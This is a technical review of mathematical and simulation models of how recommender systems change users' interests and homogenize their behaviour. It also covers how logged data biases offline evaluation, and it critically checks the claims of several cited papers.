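Jiang and colleagues draw each δ at random from between −0.01 and 0.01, so about half the items have a negative δ. By Theorem 2, interest goes to plus or minus infinity only for the items with a positive δ, though the paper states that it does so for every item. For items with a negative δ, the average step points inward, so they meet the conditions of Theorem 1 but not those of Theorem 2.

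The mistake makes little difference to the simulated systems that choose items to get clicks. When they show a self-correcting item, the user's interest in it falls, so they soon replace it. The mistake matters more for a system that picks at random, which keeps showing such items. *Existence conditions for hidden feedback loops in online recommender systems*, a follow-up by Khritankov and Pilkevich (2021), uses the same click rule but draws δ only from between 0 and 0.01, so every item is self-reinforcing.

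Under the click rule, the average step approaches δ as the probability of a click approaches 1. At δ = 0.01, interest then grows by about 1 per 100 showings, rather than exponentially as in the linear case. The click rate levels off while interest keeps growing. A user with an interest of 5 already clicks 99.3% of the time, so a rise to 50 adds less than one percentage point. In observable behaviour, a degenerate user is therefore one who almost always or almost never clicks on an item.

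### Five systems compared

In the main experiment, a system shows the user five of 100 items at each of 5,000 steps. The user's initial interests lie between −1 and 1. The simulation ran 30 times with each of five systems. The speed of change is the distance from the original interests divided by the number of steps.

| System, fastest first | How it picks the five items |
|---|---|
| Optimal Oracle | Knows every δ and takes the largest |
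| Oracle | Knows the user's exact interests and takes the highest |
| Thompson sampling | Draws a plausible click rate for each item from its record and takes the highest |
| UCB (upper confidence bound) | Takes items it has never shown, then those with the highest optimistic estimates |
| Random | Takes any five |

All the systems except Random soon narrowed their choices to about five items. In Jiang and colleagues' plots, the interest scale runs from −3 to 3 for Random but up to 40 or 50 for UCB, Thompson sampling and the Oracle.

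The paper's formulas for long-run speed help explain the gaps. If a system shows the same five items at every step, its speed approaches the square root of the sum of their squared δs. The five largest of 100 random δs average about 0.0094, which gives the Optimal Oracle a speed of about 0.021 per step. The Oracle settles on items with high interest and a positive δ, but not necessarily the largest δs, so its speed is nearer 0.013. Random shows each item only once every 20 steps on average, so its speed is about 0.002, counting only the self-reinforcing items.

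The Optimal Oracle is optimal only in how fast it drives interest to extremes. It chooses items by δ and ignores whether the user likes them, so about half of its choices start with negative interest. Repeated showings turn most of those into strong dislikes that the user never clicks on. Jiang and colleagues' plots show interest moving to both extremes under this system. Their claim that it also maximizes clicks in the long run therefore cannot be right for their simulation. A platform that wanted clicks would behave more like the Oracle and drive interest upward only.

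### Why accurate prediction makes it faster

Under the click rule, exposure raises interest most in items the user already likes. The average rise per showing is 0.76δ at an interest of 2 and 0.10δ at an interest of 0.2. A system that predicts interest accurately and always shows the top items therefore selects those that exposure reinforces most. The resulting clicks confirm its predictions and raise interest in those items further.

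Jiang and colleagues argue that showing users their favourite items leads to degeneracy as fast as possible if a "surfacing assumption" holds. Under this assumption, the items in which a user's interest is growing eventually become the user's favourites, ranked by how fast that interest grows. From then on, exposure changes the user's interest fastest for the items they like most.

A greedy system, which always recommends what the user currently likes most, can prevent a faster-growing interest from overtaking the current favourite. Suppose a user's interest in song A is 1 and grows by 2% per showing, while interest in song B is 0.2 and grows by 5%. If the system showed both songs equally often, B would overtake A after 56 showings each. A greedy system that recommends only one song at a time will show A every time, so interest in B stays at 0.2.

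Adding noise to the Oracle made degeneration faster in the simulation. The researchers added a random error of up to ±ε to each interest score, with ε between 0 and 10. Initial interests differ by at most 2, so an error of several points makes the early choices close to random and gives fast-growing items a chance to be shown. Once interest in those items reaches 20 or 30, the same error is too small to displace them. Larger errors keep the choices random for longer and spread recommendations over more items. Among the noisy versions, more noise therefore meant slower degeneration.

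Khritankov and Pilkevich added random noise with an average of zero to the user's interest that determines each click. They proved that this noise does not stop interest from growing without limit once the system has settled on a fixed set of items. In their simulations with Thompson sampling, more noise slowed the growth.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports a field experiment with an effect similar to that of surfacing a neglected item. In 2022, a large Chinese short-video platform ran a campaign against late-night viewing. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it slightly raised the ranking scores of videos in which celebrities told viewers to go to sleep. The boost ended for each user once one of these videos appeared in their feed. Late-night use rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%, and the increase lasted for weeks after the campaign.

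Luo and colleagues conclude that some users already liked celebrity content, but the system had been showing them too little of it to detect this. The reminders produced new data, and the system then recommended more related videos. The experiment therefore supports the idea that a small disturbance can redirect a recommender for a long time, but it isn't evidence that exposure made anyone's interest grow.

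### Why the pool of items has to grow

In the simulation, choosing items at random slows degeneration but doesn't prevent it, because self-reinforcing items are still shown repeatedly. If the system cannot tell which items are self-reinforcing, the only certain protection is to limit how often it shows each item. In the linear example with k = 0.05, a limit of fifty showings would stop interest from growing past 2.3.

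Limiting how many times each item can be shown uses up items. If the system fills five places at each step and shows each item at most fifty times, it needs a new item every ten steps on average. The catalogue must therefore grow at least in proportion to time. If it grows more slowly, the average number of showings per item rises without bound and eventually exceeds any fixed limit.

Jiang and colleagues go further, arguing that if the catalogue grows more slowly than linearly, the system must show at least one item infinitely often. That is true of a fixed catalogue but not of every slowly growing one. A system could show the first item once, the second twice, the third three times and so on, never returning to an earlier item. After 5,050 showings, it would have used only 100 items. But the number of showings per item would still have no upper limit, so later items could move interest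 further and further. Jiang and colleagues measure degeneracy in an endless catalogue by the largest change in interest for any single item, so their conclusion about linear growth still holds.

A large fixed catalogue can at most delay the drift to extremes. The researchers tested pools of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 items. Larger pools slowed the drift under Random, UCB and Thompson sampling. With 10,000 items, UCB takes 2,000 steps just to show every item once. Larger pools sped up the drift under the Oracle and the Optimal Oracle. For the Optimal Oracle, this is because a larger pool contains more items with a δ close to the maximum.

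They then let the pool grow to m_t = 100 + 5t^η items at step t, rounded down, and ran each system 10 times for 10,000 steps, averaging the results. The pool stays fixed when η = 0, reaches 600 items when η = 0.5, and reaches 50,100 when η = 1.

| System | η = 0 | η = 0.5 | η = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal Oracle | Degenerates | Degenerates | Degenerates |
| Oracle | Degenerates | Degenerates | Degenerates |
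| Thompson sampling | Degenerates | Degenerates | Stops |
| UCB | Degenerates | Stops, with a slight upward tilt | Stops |
| Random | Degenerates | Stops | Stops |

Linear growth in the number of items makes it possible to limit degeneracy, but the system still has to use the new items. The Oracle doesn't, because a new item starts with an interest of at most 1, too low to be chosen over one that has already reached 10. UCB gives new items priority, so when η = 1 and five new items arrive at every step, it never shows an item twice. A music service run this way would prevent degeneracy, but it would never replay a listener's favourite song.

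"Stops" here refers only to the 10,000 steps simulated. When η = 0.5, a system that picks at random shows each original item about 128 times in that period, compared with 500 times if the pool is fixed. The count keeps rising roughly with the square root of time, so interest in self-reinforcing items would keep moving in a longer simulation. When η = 1, the count is only about 6 and rises with the logarithm of time, which is slow enough to ignore in practice.

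Adding new items is a harder remedy to apply if the "items" are categories. A streaming service may add thousands of songs a day, but it cannot add genres nearly that fast. If each new country song reinforces a listener's taste for country music, a growing catalogue does not keep that taste from becoming extreme, and the service would have to limit how often it shows country music.

*Investing to protect teen wellbeing on YouTube* (Beser and Graham, 2025) describes a safeguard that changes the sequence of videos for teenagers to spread out certain categories. YouTube considers these categories harmless in a single viewing but potentially a problem for some teenagers when viewed repeatedly. It began with videos that compare idealized body types and videos of intimidation or fights without contact, and later added others, including get-rich-quick schemes.

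### What the model leaves out

In the model, interest in an item changes only when the system shows it. Real people also forget, find what they were looking for or move on to something else. Khritankov and Pilkevich modelled this by letting interest reset at random. If interest in an item returns to its starting level with probability q at each step, its average growth is at most 0.005 × (1/q − 1), where 0.005 is the average δ in their simulation. A reset every 100 steps on average would therefore keep average growth below 0.5, even with a fixed catalogue. The bound held in simulations of all four selection methods they tried. Such a user is still weakly degenerate, because very long stretches without a reset eventually occur, but interest no longer drifts permanently away from its starting level. Whether a catalogue must keep growing therefore depends on how quickly people lose interest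 on their own.

Jiang and colleagues also assume that items are independent, so in their model, listening to hours of jazz doesn't affect a person's interest in blues or the time they have left for podcasts. They treat users as independent too and model only one, so the model can describe a person's interest becoming extreme but not whether different people become more alike.

The theory is nonetheless often cited for the dangers of recommenders. *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (Mariano and Frasca, 2026) cites it for the claim that maximizing short-term engagement with too little exploration can make preferences drift to extremes. In that paper's own model, however, people have anchored opinions, and instability can arise when the reward for engagement outweighs the penalties. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and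 Manjunath, 2024) assumes that preferences move towards whatever the system recommends, and finds that algorithms that explore less can polarize users.

The theorems prove what follows if exposure reinforces interest, and the simulation builds that reinforcement into half of its items, so neither is evidence that real users react this way. Testing the theory requires a measure of interest that is separate from exposure. The version of the paper on the conference website reports an attempt at this with MovieLens film ratings, but the results were inconclusive and depended on which stand-in for interest the researchers used.

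## Other models of how interests respond to recommendations

In Jiang and colleagues' theory, interest becomes extreme because exposure reinforces it. Other researchers assume instead that people hold on to their first opinion, turn against what they dislike or get bored. Their models predict different long-run results and suggest different remedies.

### A user who stays ahead of the prediction

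*Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues, 2021) keeps reinforcement but drops the assumption that items are independent. Its recommender uses matrix factorization, so a user's reaction to one item changes the scores of all similar items. The recommender predicts that a user will like an item of score s with probability σ(s), the same function as in Jiang and colleagues' click rule. It shows each item with probability proportional to e^(βs), so when β is large it nearly always shows the highest-scoring item.

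The user's actual probability of liking the item is slightly more extreme than the prediction:

π = σ(s) + γ·a·r(s), where r(s) = 2.33·s·e^(−s²).

The number γ, between 0 and 1, measures how easily the user is swayed. The factor a is how far the probability can still move, which is 1 − σ(s) for a positive score and σ(s) for a negative one. The drift function r peaks at a score of about 0.7 and is below 0.1 by a score of 2, which reflects the assumption that people with firm opinions change little. With γ = 0.5 and a score of 0.5, the system predicts a 62% chance of a like, but the true chance is 79%.

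The system then corrects its error by updating the user's vector. It adds the average of (π − σ(s))x, multiplied by a learning rate, where x is the vector of the item shown. The scores of liked items tend to rise, but the user's reactions then shift again, so the prediction never matches them. Kalimeris and colleagues prove that if the items vary in every dimension, the only user vector that the updates leave unchanged is zero. Any other vector gets longer at every step, because each update multiplies it by a matrix whose eigenvalues all exceed 1.

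They also state that when the item features are uncorrelated, every score grows in size and keeps its sign. This is true with one item per dimension but not in general. For example, three items might have vectors 120 degrees apart, and a user might like the second, dislike the third and very slightly like the first. The system shows the second item most often, and what it learns lowers the scores of items whose vectors point away from the second's, so the first item's score can turn negative.

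A score that grows at every step can still grow very slowly. For a single item with a vector of length 1, a learning rate of 1 and γ = 0.5, a score that starts at 0.2 reaches 2 after about 55 steps, 3 after about 8,000 and 4 after about 12 million. The predicted chance of a like is 88% at a score of 2, 95% at 3 and 98% at 4.

In simulations with 100,000 artificial items, and with film and music ratings from MovieLens and Yahoo, users' chances of liking an item moved towards either 0 or 1. Another simulation made 1% of the items "problematic" and gave users an initial leaning towards them. When that share was cut to 0.1%, the system still showed these users more and more problematic items, because similar ordinary items served as a bridge.

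The proposed remedy is to make the system learn more slowly, for example with a learning rate that declines over time. This slowed the drift in simulation, but partly because the model defines the user's liking relative to the system's current prediction. If the system stopped learning, the simulated user would stop changing too, whatever the system kept showing, whereas a real person could keep changing.

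On Facebook, Kalimeris and colleagues tested a blunter remedy. They found users for whom borderline nudity had averaged more than 25% of the videos shown over a week. For 37,000 of these users, they multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1. Over three weeks, these users saw progressively less of it than a control group of the same size, and their likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%. The result supports demotion, but it does not fit well with the drift rule. If exposure had made these users like such videos more, showing fewer of them should at first have reduced positive reactions.

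### Turning towards an item or away from it

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, give all user and item vectors a length of 1, so only direction matters and scores run from −1 to 1. After the system shows item q, the user's vector p changes to

p + η(p·q)q, rescaled to length 1.

Each showing turns users towards an item they like or away from one they dislike. Repeated showings of the same item each divide the tangent of the angle between user and item by 1 + η. With η = 0.1, a user who starts 60 degrees from a song (a score of 0.5) is 14 degrees from it after twenty plays (a score of 0.97). A user who starts at 120 degrees ends up with a score of −0.97.

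In this model, interest in a song cannot grow without limit, but it displaces other interests. As the user's vector approaches the song's, scores for items whose vectors are at right angles to the song's fall to zero.

In this model, a system can score highly by repeatedly recommending any item the user likes slightly, since repetition turns it into a favourite. It can do this without learning much about what people want. If it gives each user the catalogue item that best matches their interests, people with somewhat different tastes converge on the same item, which Dean and Morgenstern call mode collapse. If it shows everyone the same item, the population splits into those who love it and those who hate it.

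The system can leave a user's taste where it was by mixing items at random. Suppose one song lies 30 degrees to the left of the user's taste and another 30 degrees to the right. Showing each song half the time pulls the taste equally in both directions, so it stays near the middle. In general, the taste tends towards the leading eigenvector of the average of qqᵀ over the items shown, so the system can choose a mix whose leading eigenvector matches the user's initial taste. The proof requires recommendations to move users' tastes less over time, since otherwise the tastes keep fluctuating.

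The mix also needs items close enough to the user. If the two songs lie 50 degrees to either side, the balance is unstable, and the user drifts until they like one song and dislike the other.

### Opinions with an anchor

A reader can also move towards content they disagree with. Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2018), in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, model one reader of a news aggregator, whose opinion o on an issue lies between −1 and 1. Each article takes a position p of −1 or 1, and the opinion follows

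o_{t+1} = a·o_0 + b·o_t + c·p_t, where a + b + c = 1.

The weight a sets the influence of the reader's original view, b the influence of memory, and c the influence of the latest article. The reader clicks with probability (1 + o·p)/2. The recommender shows the side with the higher click rate so far with probability 1 − ε, and the other side with probability ε.

Every headline pulls the reader towards its side, clicked or not. The reader's bias therefore affects only the clicks, and it can distort the opinion only through the recommender. In the long run, the opinion averages

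(a·o_0 ± c(1 − 2ε))/(a + c),

with a plus sign if the system settles on positive articles and a minus sign if it settles on negative ones.

With a = 0.2, b = 0.7, c = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, a reader who starts at 0.3 averages 0.5 if the system settles on positive articles. If early clicks favour negative articles, the same reader can end up averaging −0.1. The click rate is then 54.5% instead of 72.5%, but the system tends to keep recommending negative articles because they have made the reader slightly prefer them. With an evenly mixed feed, the reader would average 0.2. The anchor keeps all three averages well short of the extremes.

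More randomness reduces both the distortion and the number of clicks. For a reader with no initial leaning and the same weights, raising ε from 0.05 to 0.275 halves the distortion, from 0.3 to 0.15. The gain in click rate over a random feed falls from 13.5 percentage points to 3.4.

### Boredom

In models of satiation, exposure lowers enjoyment and time away restores it. *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects* (Liu, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues, 2020) gives each item a satiation level z. After each turn, z becomes ρ(z + 1) if the user got the item and ρz if not, plus random noise. The share of satiation that carries over is ρ, which is below 1. Enjoyment is the item's base value minus λz, where λ sets how strongly satiation lowers enjoyment.

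With ρ = 0.5 and λ = 1, a song worth 1.75 when fresh is worth 1.25 on a second play in a row and 1 on a third. Without noise, its value never falls below 0.75, and it recovers almost fully after a few turns without a play.

A greedy recommender, which drives interest to extremes in Jiang and colleagues' model, produces variety here. If all items have the same base value and satiate at the same rate, it plays them in rotation, and Liu and colleagues prove that this is the best possible sequence. If the items differ, resting a favourite early can give a higher total, so the recommender has to plan several turns ahead. Suppose a second song is worth 1 when fresh. Over three turns, a greedy system can play the favourite each time, for a total of 1.75 + 1.25 + 1 = 4. Playing the second song in the middle gives 1.75 + 1 + 1.5 = 4.25.

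### Information cocoons

*How do we get stuck in dead ends on online information platforms?*, by Piao and colleagues at Tsinghua University (2023), presents a model that borrows from statistical physics. In the model, what a person sees narrows because the system matches new content to earlier content and positive feedback strengthens the match. Negative feedback and random exploration counteract this narrowing. Depending on the balance, the user sees diverse information, enters a partial "information cocoon", or enters a deep one limited to a few topics. The model predicts critical transitions between these states, so a small change in the balance can have a large effect near a threshold. A platform could therefore reduce narrowing by giving more weight to dislikes and adding some random content.

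Piao and colleagues based the model on more than 500 million records from a video dataset and Microsoft News. According to Tsinghua University, information entropy fell over a year for more than 57% of active users. If entropy merely fluctuated, it would fall for about half of them, so this figure alone is weak evidence of a general trend. People may also settle on a few favourite topics without a recommender.

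### The recommender as a controller

De Pasquale and colleagues describe the user as a system with a hidden state x, such as an opinion, and an observable output y, such as a click. If r is the recommendation, then

x_{t+1} = f(x_t, r_t) and y_t = g(x_t, r_t).

A thermostat changes the temperature of a room but not the way its thermometer works. A recommender influences both the state and the measurement.

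In one example, a person's interest in political news, x_t, runs from 0 to 1 and follows x_{t+1} = (1 − w)x_t + w·r_t, where r_t is the recommended content's position on the same scale and w is how strongly that content shifts interest. The system shows content at 1 to anyone above 0.5 and content at 0 to everyone else. With w = 0.1, two people who start at 0.51 and 0.49 reach 0.94 and 0.06 after twenty steps.

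This happens because the system gives opposite recommendations to people who differ only slightly. Suppose it instead showed r = 0.5 + G(x − 0.5), where G is the strength of its response, which control engineers call the gain. Each step would then multiply a person's distance from 0.5 by 1 + w(G − 1). With G = 2 the factor is 1.1, so small differences grow. With G = 0.5 the factor is 0.95, so differences fade. With G = 1 the system shows people exactly their own position, so they stay there. In this model, accurate personalization does harm only when the system exaggerates people's differences, as it does when it always shows the top-ranked item.

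De Pasquale and colleagues lower the response by replacing a fraction ε of recommendations with content drawn evenly from the whole range. At ε = 0.2, the average recommendation to someone above 0.5 is 0.9, so they hover around 0.9 instead of approaching 1. In their simulation of 100 users, more randomness reduced both polarization and engagement. This trade-off assumes that people engage with content they agree with, but De Pasquale and colleagues note that offensive or enraging content can also attract engagement.

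The measurement problem remains even if the system interprets clicks correctly. The reader in Rossi and colleagues' model who moved from 0.3 to −0.1 now clicks on 55% of negative articles and 45% of positive ones. A system that divides clicks by displays will correctly infer a slight negative leaning, but it can't detect that the leaning has changed. Dividing clicks by displays recovered the true appeal of songs A and B only because nobody's taste had changed.

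Dean and Morgenstern show that if a system's test items cover every dimension and the responses contain no noise, the responses distinguish a user's original taste from others nearby, even though each test shifts the taste. But to calculate the original taste, the system must already know the update rule, which describes how recommendations change tastes.

### Telling the models apart

Click logs alone are poor evidence for any of these rules. If someone clicks on more and more jazz, their interest may be growing, or the system may be getting better at choosing jazz for a person whose taste is constant. A better test would randomly vary how often people see something, measure their interest separately from their clicks, and measure it again after a break. The main rules predict different results for this test.

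| Rule | Repeated exposure to something liked | Repeated exposure to something disliked | After a break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift ahead of the prediction | Liking grows | Dislike grows | No change |
| Turning towards or away | Liking grows and unrelated interests shrink | Dislike grows | No change |
| Anchored opinion | Opinion moves towards the content | Opinion moves towards the content | Opinion returns towards the original view |
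| Satiation | Enjoyment falls | Enjoyment falls | Enjoyment recovers |

The test would have to run for a long time because several rules could hold at once. For example, a listener might tire of a song in an afternoon but grow fonder of its genre over a year.

Researchers have mostly assumed these rules rather than estimated them from users' behaviour. Kalimeris and colleagues took starting vectors from real ratings but chose the drift function themselves. Rossi and colleagues simulated their reader, and Dean and Morgenstern left open how to estimate such dynamics from data. Liu and colleagues do provide a method for estimating satiation. It repeats each item to see how quickly enjoyment falls, then uses the estimates to plan recommendations. Piao and colleagues' model is the most closely connected to large-scale records, but entropy can fall without any change in what people want.

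In 2026, De Pasquale and colleagues still listed the scarcity of validated models and the difficulty of getting long-term data among the field's major challenges. Tech Policy Press' *From Filter Bubbles, Echo Chambers, and Rabbit Holes to Feedback Loops* points out that studies have demonstrated each link between engagement, recommendations and beliefs in at least one setting. The effects tend to be small or to depend on context, and the studies use different measures, so their combined results are not evidence of a complete loop.

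## Simulated users who become more alike when the system retrains

The models of drift, anchoring and boredom all let recommendations change what a person wants. Chaney and colleagues instead keep their simulated users' preferences fixed. When the system kept retraining on choices it had influenced, users came to behave more alike than their preferences warranted. The size of this effect depends heavily on which users one compares.

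### How a list sways people who know what they like

Each simulated user has weights on 20 attributes, which could stand for genres, and the weights sum to 1. Each item has weights on the same attributes, and most items belong almost entirely to one of them. The value V of an item to a user is close to the dot product of their weights, so someone with a weight of 0.3 on comedy gets about 0.3 from a pure comedy. Some attributes are popular with users in general, so tastes partly overlap from the start.

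Before choosing, a user knows only part of an item's value:

V = P + Q,

where P is the part the user can judge in advance and Q is the part they discover afterwards. On average, P is 98% of V. The platform observes neither. The user picks the item with the highest value of

P × n^−0.8,

where n is the item's place on the list.

Suppose the first film in the list is worth 0.30 to the user and the second is worth 0.45. The position discount reduces the second value to 0.26, so the user chooses the first film despite knowing that the second is better. An item in second place must be worth at least 1.74 times as much as the first to be chosen over it. Chaney and colleagues report that their results also held with other discounts.

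The recommender therefore works almost entirely by directing users' attention. Because only 2% of an item's value is left for users to discover, the recommender has little chance to find them things they could not have judged for themselves, which is what people often want from one.

Each of the community's 100 users takes one item per step and never takes the same item twice. Ten new items arrive at every step, and the system mixes them in with its recommendations to represent things people find on their own. The researchers compared six recommenders and averaged the results over ten randomly generated worlds.

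| Recommender | What it ranks items by |
|---|---|
| Popularity | The number of times users have chosen the item |
| Content filtering | The match between the item's attributes and a profile learned from the user's choices |
| Matrix factorization | The dot product of vectors learned from everyone's choices |
| Social filtering | The choices of people connected to the user |
| Random | Nothing |
| Ideal | The item's true value to the user |

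Nobody could build the ideal recommender, because it requires knowing V. Its purpose is to show how much people would overlap if everyone got the best possible list.

### Training once and training at every step

In the single-training version, users spend 50 start-up steps choosing from new items in random order. The system then trains once and makes recommendations for another 50 steps. In the repeated version, the start-up lasts only 10 steps, and the system retrains on all the choices so far at each of the remaining 90 steps.

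The paper also mentions 1,000 time intervals, but both versions add up to 100 steps. The number is probably the size of the final catalogue, since ten new items at each of 100 steps make 1,000 items. *T-RECS* (Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues, 2021) rebuilt the simulation from its published description and also used 100 steps and 1,000 items.

To measure homogenization, Chaney and colleagues pair each user with the person whose profile, as learned by the recommender, is most similar. They compute the Jaccard index of the pair's consumption, then subtract the index the pair would have under ideal recommendations, because people with similar tastes should choose many of the same things. If two users have each consumed 100 items and share 40, their index is 40/160 = 0.25. If they would have shared 20 under ideal recommendations, the ideal index is 20/180 = 0.11, and the excess is 0.14.

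After a single training, overlap rose slightly above the ideal level and then returned to it. With repeated training, every system except random pushed overlap above the ideal level, and the excess grew as retraining continued.

Chaney and colleagues also paired users at random to measure homogenization across the whole population. With repeated training, popularity ranking produced the most homogenization, followed by matrix factorization and social filtering at similar levels. Content filtering produced the least, though still more than the ideal.

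The extra overlap brought users no matching gain in value. With repeated training, popularity ranking and matrix factorization served users worse than random lists did, while content filtering and social filtering did at least as well as random. Chaney and colleagues suggest that item attributes and social ties give those two systems a more stable basis than past choices. But this information is unusually good in the simulation, which derives the item labels from the true attributes and builds the social network from true similarities in taste. Random lists are also a fairly strong baseline when users can recognize almost everything they like.

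Systems with similar homogenization could have different Gini coefficients for item consumption. In the four-song example, users' choices could overlap completely with a coefficient of either 0 or 0.75.

### Does the overlap do the harm?

Simulated users who lost more value relative to the ideal generally overlapped more with their nearest neighbour. This is a correlation, and both effects could have the same cause. If a system mistakes a jazz fan for a typical pop listener, the fan gets worse recommendations and ends up playing the same songs as pop listeners. The mistake causes both effects, but the overlap itself does the fan no harm, since two people with identical tastes could receive identical lists without losing any value.

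Testing whether overlap does harm would require changing the overlap without changing the accuracy of the recommendations. Chaney and colleagues briefly tried reweighting the training data, which raised value and reduced homogenization, but the same result would be expected if both depend on accuracy.

The comparison between the two training schedules has a similar weakness, because they differ in more than the number of trainings. In the repeated version, recommendations shape 90 steps instead of 50, and the first model learns from only ten choices per user. Later lists can also include items that arrived after the start-up. Comparing each system with an ideal one on the same schedule accounts for the difference in available items, but not for the smaller amount of start-up data. A version trained once after ten steps would have isolated the effect of retraining better.

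The ideal level of overlap also depends on what people value. Chaney and colleagues give each item a fixed value, regardless of what else the user has consumed. They point out that a varied collection is probably more useful than a set of similar items, which would make the effects larger. But popular items also have social value, as Tennenholtz and colleagues noted, and this would raise the ideal level of overlap.

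The rule against choosing an item twice suits films and news better than music. It forces users to move on from their favourites to items they like less, whereas a music listener could keep returning to the same few albums whatever the system recommended. Chaney and colleagues expect that allowing repeats, with the item worth less to the user each time, would make little difference. That is a reasonable guess for films but needs testing for songs.

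They also conclude that retraining leads users to consume a narrower range of items. Their overlap measure cannot establish this, because every user has consumed 100 different items by the end of a simulation under every system, and the Jaccard index does not measure how varied those items are. Anwar and colleagues measured differences between users separately from the variety within each user's consumption, in a simulation that also fixes preferences and allows each item once per user. Recommenders based on past consumption made users more alike by drawing them towards the same blockbusters, but had little effect on the variety within each user's consumption.

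### One line of code

Lucherini and colleagues ran their replication to demonstrate T-RECS, an open-source Python package for simulating recommender systems. They ran 400 trials of each recommender in each version and found broadly the same pattern as the original study. Homogenization was much greater with repeated training, and random lists produced about as much overlap as ideal ones. After a single training, overlap with most systems rose and then either fell or grew more slowly, so it returned to the ideal level less uniformly than in the original.

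The replication used a different form of matrix factorization from the original, and the team had to guess at details that the original paper left open, such as whether a new item stays on a user's list after the step in which it first appears. They tried many versions and chose the one whose results were closest to the original, which makes the agreement weaker evidence than if they had fixed the details in advance.

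Winecoff, Sun and colleagues (2021) explain in *Simulation as Experiment* that they first misread the method and paired users by their true preferences instead of the profiles the system had learned. The two versions differ by one line in a program of several hundred. When users were paired by true preferences, the ideal recommender homogenized them more than matrix factorization and content filtering did, and far more than random lists did.

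Both results can be true of the same system. Suppose Ana and Ben have the same taste, and Carla's is different. Ideal recommendations would give Ana and Ben many of the same songs. If the system wrongly treats Ana as similar to Carla, Ana's recommendations will overlap too much with Carla's and too little with Ben's. Pairing users by learned profile matches Ana with Carla and shows the excess overlap, while pairing them by true preference matches Ana with Ben and shows the shortfall.

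Pairing users by learned profile also biases the result upwards. Matrix factorization gives two users similar vectors partly because their past choices overlap, so the closest pairs will tend to have unusually high overlap. Some excess over the ideal would appear even if the lists affected no one. The pairs also change whenever the system retrains, so a rising average doesn't mean any particular pair is becoming more alike.

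The population-wide result is better evidence that retraining makes different people more alike, because comparing random pairs avoids these problems. However, it comes from ten simulated worlds, and Chaney and colleagues published it without error bars. Anwar and colleagues' simulation gives a similar result. Barlacchi and colleagues, who start from real purchase and listening histories, find that the size of the effect varies widely with the recommender and the data.

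### When creators follow the clicks

In the original simulation, new items come from a fixed distribution. Lucherini and colleagues replaced that distribution with creators who adapt. Each creator starts out almost equally likely to make an item with any attribute. After each step, creators shift towards the attributes of their own items that users chose.

Over 500 steps, creators became much more specialized under all six recommenders, most of all under popularity ranking and social filtering. They also specialized when the lists were random, so the recommender cannot be the only cause. A creator whose comedies happen to do well makes more comedies, which then have more chances to do well, so early luck has a lasting effect, much as it does in a Pólya urn.

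This extension also shows a limit of the Jaccard index. If two people follow different creators whose work grows more similar, their index stays at 0 even though they now consume similar things. Lucherini and colleagues therefore switched to the average distance between the typical items that pairs of users consume. They report that this distance rose above the level needed for the best recommendations, and they interpret the rise as homogenization. But a greater distance would mean that users had grown less alike, so the result, as described, doesn't support their conclusion.

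### Why offline tests favour the system that collected the data

Algorithmic confounding affects testing as well as training. In a standard offline test, researchers hide part of a log, train a model on the rest and check how highly it ranks the hidden items. A common score is nDCG (normalized discounted cumulative gain). Before normalization, a hidden item scores 1 if the model ranks it first, 0.5 if it ranks it third, and less at lower ranks.

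Chaney and colleagues simulated two identical communities, one with recommendations from matrix factorization and the other with recommendations from social filtering. They trained both methods on 80% of each community's log and tested them on the remaining 20%. Each method scored better on data from the community where it had been used. Yet social filtering gave users more true value in both cases, so a company that ran matrix factorization and relied on this test would have kept the worse system.

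The bias arises because users mostly choose from what they see. If matrix factorization put a song at the top of someone's list and they played it, that song may become a test item, and matrix factorization is likely to rank it highly again. Social filtering might put a different song first, one the person would have enjoyed more but never noticed, and the test would count it as a miss.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Category Means Move*, measured how strongly a real log depends on the system that produced it. The Chinese short-video platform Kuaishou sometimes replaced one video in a user's list with a random one. For the same 12,472 users and 5,486 videos, people watched an average of 34% of a video when the normal system had selected it and 13% when it appeared at random. The two logs contain different pairings of people and videos, and the normal system tries to match them,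 so a gap is a sign of successful personalization, but it also means that a normal log greatly overstates how much a typical user would watch a typical video. The order of the 38 content categories was more stable, with a rank correlation of 0.78 between the logs and seven of the top ten categories the same in both.

Chaney and colleagues warn that MovieLens, a film site whose ratings researchers use as a standard test, could favour collaborative filtering because the site itself uses that method to recommend films. *Our Model Achieves Excellent Performance on MovieLens* (Fan, Ji and colleagues, 2023) describes how the site collects ratings. The site shows a page of films, the user rates some of them, and those ratings determine the next page. Since late 2014, the site has ranked films by a score that gives 90% of the weight to the predicted rating and 10% to recent popularity. By default,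 a form of collaborative filtering produces the predicted rating.

Nearly half of the users studied entered all their ratings in a single day, so they were mostly rating from memory, and not in the order in which they watched the films. Models that predict the next rating from the order of earlier ones still depended on that order. When Fan and colleagues shuffled it in the training data, the share of cases in which the right film made the top ten fell by 42% to 52%. They attribute the drop to the models having learned the sequence in which the site presents films. People may also recall related films together, but that wouldn't make the order reflect their viewing habits either.

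A stronger check requires ratings of randomly selected items. *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems* (Jadidinejad, Macdonald and Ounis, 2021) compares how 104 models ranked in ordinary tests and in tests on such ratings. It uses Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. Without ties, the two tests put a fraction (1 + τ)/2 of the model pairs in the same order.

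For songs on Yahoo, τ was 0.62, so the ordinary test put about 81% of pairs in the right order. For a small dataset of coats, τ was only 0.20, or 60% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The coat data are weaker evidence about recommenders because the 290 participants themselves chose which coats to rate in the ordinary sample. When Jadidinejad and colleagues left out the five most popular items in each dataset, τ rose to 0.72 for the songs and 0.51 for the coats.

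A few popular items can decide which model scores higher. On MovieLens, BPR beat a weighted form of matrix factorization by 0.373 to 0.369. Four of the 3,449 films supplied about 1% of the test ratings, and BPR did far better on those four. On the other 99% of the ratings, the weighted method won by 0.350 to 0.339. MovieLens has no random ratings to show which model is better, and Jadidinejad and colleagues estimated exposure from popularity, so the four films may simply be widely liked. In the Yahoo data, leaving out the five most popular songs produced a similar reversal, and the model that won without them also won on the random test, by 0.172 to 0.169.

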